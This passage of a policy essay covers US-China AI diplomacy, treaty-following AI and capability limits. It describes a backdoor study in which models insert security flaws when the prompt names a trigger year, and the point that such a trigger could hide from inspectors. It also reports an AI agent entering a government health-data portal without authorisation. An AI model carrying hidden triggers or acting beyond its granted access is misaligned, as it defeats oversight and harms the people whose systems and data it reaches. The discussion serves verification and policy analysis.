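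Sun Chenghao, writing in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, expects difficulties with verification and a lack of trust to hinder any agreement that touches nuclear weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests instead that the two governments review those systems one decision at a time and identify where AI would be too dangerous, starting with talks between scholars and retired officers.

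### AI built to obey a treaty

Even if leaders can't bind their successors, they may be able to constrain the AI systems those successors will use. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI have proposed "treaty-following AI", meaning AI agents that refuse any order that would break an agreement their government has signed. A president who wanted to break the agreement would have to do so without help from the AI that made cheating possible. This is less ambitious than coherent extrapolated volition, because the AI would need to understand a text rather than the wishes of all humanity.

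Anthropic already tries something related in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which tells the model to refuse to help any group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power. A foreign government would notice that the document covers Anthropic's general-purpose models but not all of its specialized ones. It would also notice that the document leaves open what "illegitimate" means, and a coalition of elected governments that set out to contain China would probably think itself legitimate.

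Checking such a model is harder than reading its instructions. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. A Chinese inspector could test an American model for months and never find the phrase that releases it from the treaty. The model's owner could also retrain it later. As with an AI meant to serve everyone, inspectors would have to confirm that the laboratory was not running a different model, which again raises the problem of inspecting the chips.

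### Limits accepted before the power shift

All of these devices are weaker if they take effect only after the leader has its advantage. The leader could instead accept a limit beforehand that leaves the rival able to defend itself. In November 1921, when the United States had the money to outbuild every other navy, its secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 large American warships in service or under construction. The treaty that followed allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five American tons. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain also agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. Without stronger bases there, they would struggle to attack Japan.

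Japan could check the American concessions in the Washington Naval Treaty by counting ships and photographing bases, so it did not have to rely on American goodwill. The United States would also have needed years to reverse either concession. But Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and seven years later it was at war with the United States. The treaty is therefore a good example of both how to reassure a rival and why the side that is ahead might hesitate to do so.

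An AI leader could cap its computing power, let its rival buy chips, or agree not to build defences that would make the rival's nuclear weapons ineffective. China could use satellites to check fairly well for new radars and interceptors, but it would have a much harder time checking for software designed to disable its missiles.

Such limits can work even if the leader isn't good. In the earlier worked example, peace was possible even with a completely selfish leader if the rival's chance of winning stayed above about 43 percent. A limit that kept the chance above that level would have done more for the rival than a sincere promise to share everything. But a leader that accepts such a limit no longer has a decisive advantage, so a benevolent planner would have to decide whether the plan was still worth pursuing.

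### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Neither government has accepted a limit of this kind. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the second round never happened after Donald Trump returned to office. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. He also planned to build American values into AI practices and then "roll those out to the world", which is unlikely to have persuaded Beijing that it was helping to write the rules.

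Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first new round of talks in New York in September, during trade negotiations, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Xi went to Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

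The channel could prevent an accidental war. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company on its own, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing so before Beijing decided how to retaliate. But officials can report only what they know, and companies may be slow to tell them. CCTV's *中美AI“拐点”？* (2026) ("A turning point for Chinese and American AI?") recounts how an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-data portal in June, for which the company publicly apologized at the end of September. In the same programme, Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, says he understands that the channel is already running. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

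It is unclear whether the November round took place. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue and hoped to exchange methods of testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leaders met on 19 November and discussed AI, but Xinhua's Chinese report of the meeting does not mention a separate round. Five days later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the round only as due that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next"). Neither government seems to have announced a round by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the summit may have replaced it.

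Bessent said the leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This has some value. CCTV's programme also repeats a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because a chatbot had wrongly described its cargo, and stopped when an officer rechecked the intelligence. But China has no way of knowing whether an American officer weighed a decision or just pressed a button, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. A leader could also keep the pledge while using a decisive advantage, as long as a person gave the orders.

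BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Scholars at Fudan University had written in May that chips were the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity, and by that test Beijing learned more from the new restrictions than from the summit.

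### A limit proposed by OpenAI

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further than either government by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

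Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the perplexity would be about 5.7, as if the model had been choosing evenly among 5.7 words each time. The measure is appealing because anyone with access to a model and some fresh text can calculate the same number.

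Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had already given reason to doubt the measure in 2022, when they found that even small language models predicted text better than people do but could do very little else as well as a person.

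From China's perspective, the proposal has one advantage over the September plan for pacing AI. If American laboratories stopped at a limit for a year, Chinese laboratories a few months behind could reach the same limit, and the American lead would shrink without anyone having to promise anything. Americans who want to keep the lead might reject the proposal for that reason, or insist that China accept the same limit first. China would need some way to test the strongest models inside American laboratories, not only the ones on sale. It would also want a say in who changed the limits, since they would change over time.

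### Whether to lead first or bind oneself first

Supporters of an eventual deal disagree about when to make it. Amodei and Aschenbrenner would build a lead first and then negotiate, and Bessent takes much the same view. Their best argument is that a rival rarely gives up anything valuable to a country it expects to overtake. They can point to the 1987 missile treaty. NATO began to deploy new missiles in Europe in late 1983, the Soviet delegates walked out of the talks, and four years later Moscow agreed to abolish the whole class of weapons. Bessent could add that China has joined talks in 2026 while it is behind.

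The Baruch Plan fits this view poorly, because the United States has never negotiated from a stronger position and it got nothing. The Soviet Union of 1987 also differed from a country facing a decisive advantage, because it had thousands of other warheads to protect it if it misjudged American intentions. A rival that is about to lose that kind of protection has more reason to distrust an offer as the leader grows stronger. What China has agreed to so far also requires very little of it, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue commits neither side to slow down.

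Critics such as Katzke and Futerman would have the leader hold back while its restraint can still reassure others, but the rival may not hold back too. Gromyko's proposal would have had the United States destroy its bombs while Soviet scientists kept building theirs, and Japan used the years of naval limits to prepare for when the limits ended. A leader that binds itself first, without inspection, takes the same risk it was asking its rival to take, which is to rely on the other side's goodwill.

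The two sides can avoid some of this by moving in small steps, none large enough to ruin the side that takes it. The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out such a strategy in 1962. One side announces a modest concession, makes it, and follows it with others for some time even if the other side doesn't respond. If the other side reciprocates, later concessions can be larger. John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Within two months Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

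Small steps work best when power shifts slowly. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a single month of cheating could matter more than all the earlier concessions, so the two governments would need inspectors in place before that happens. They could start modestly. For example, the United States might let Chinese companies keep renting a fixed amount of computing power abroad, and China might let inspectors count the chips in one of its largest data centres, with Washington promising not to use the count to tighten its controls. China could see within weeks whether the rented machines were still running. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
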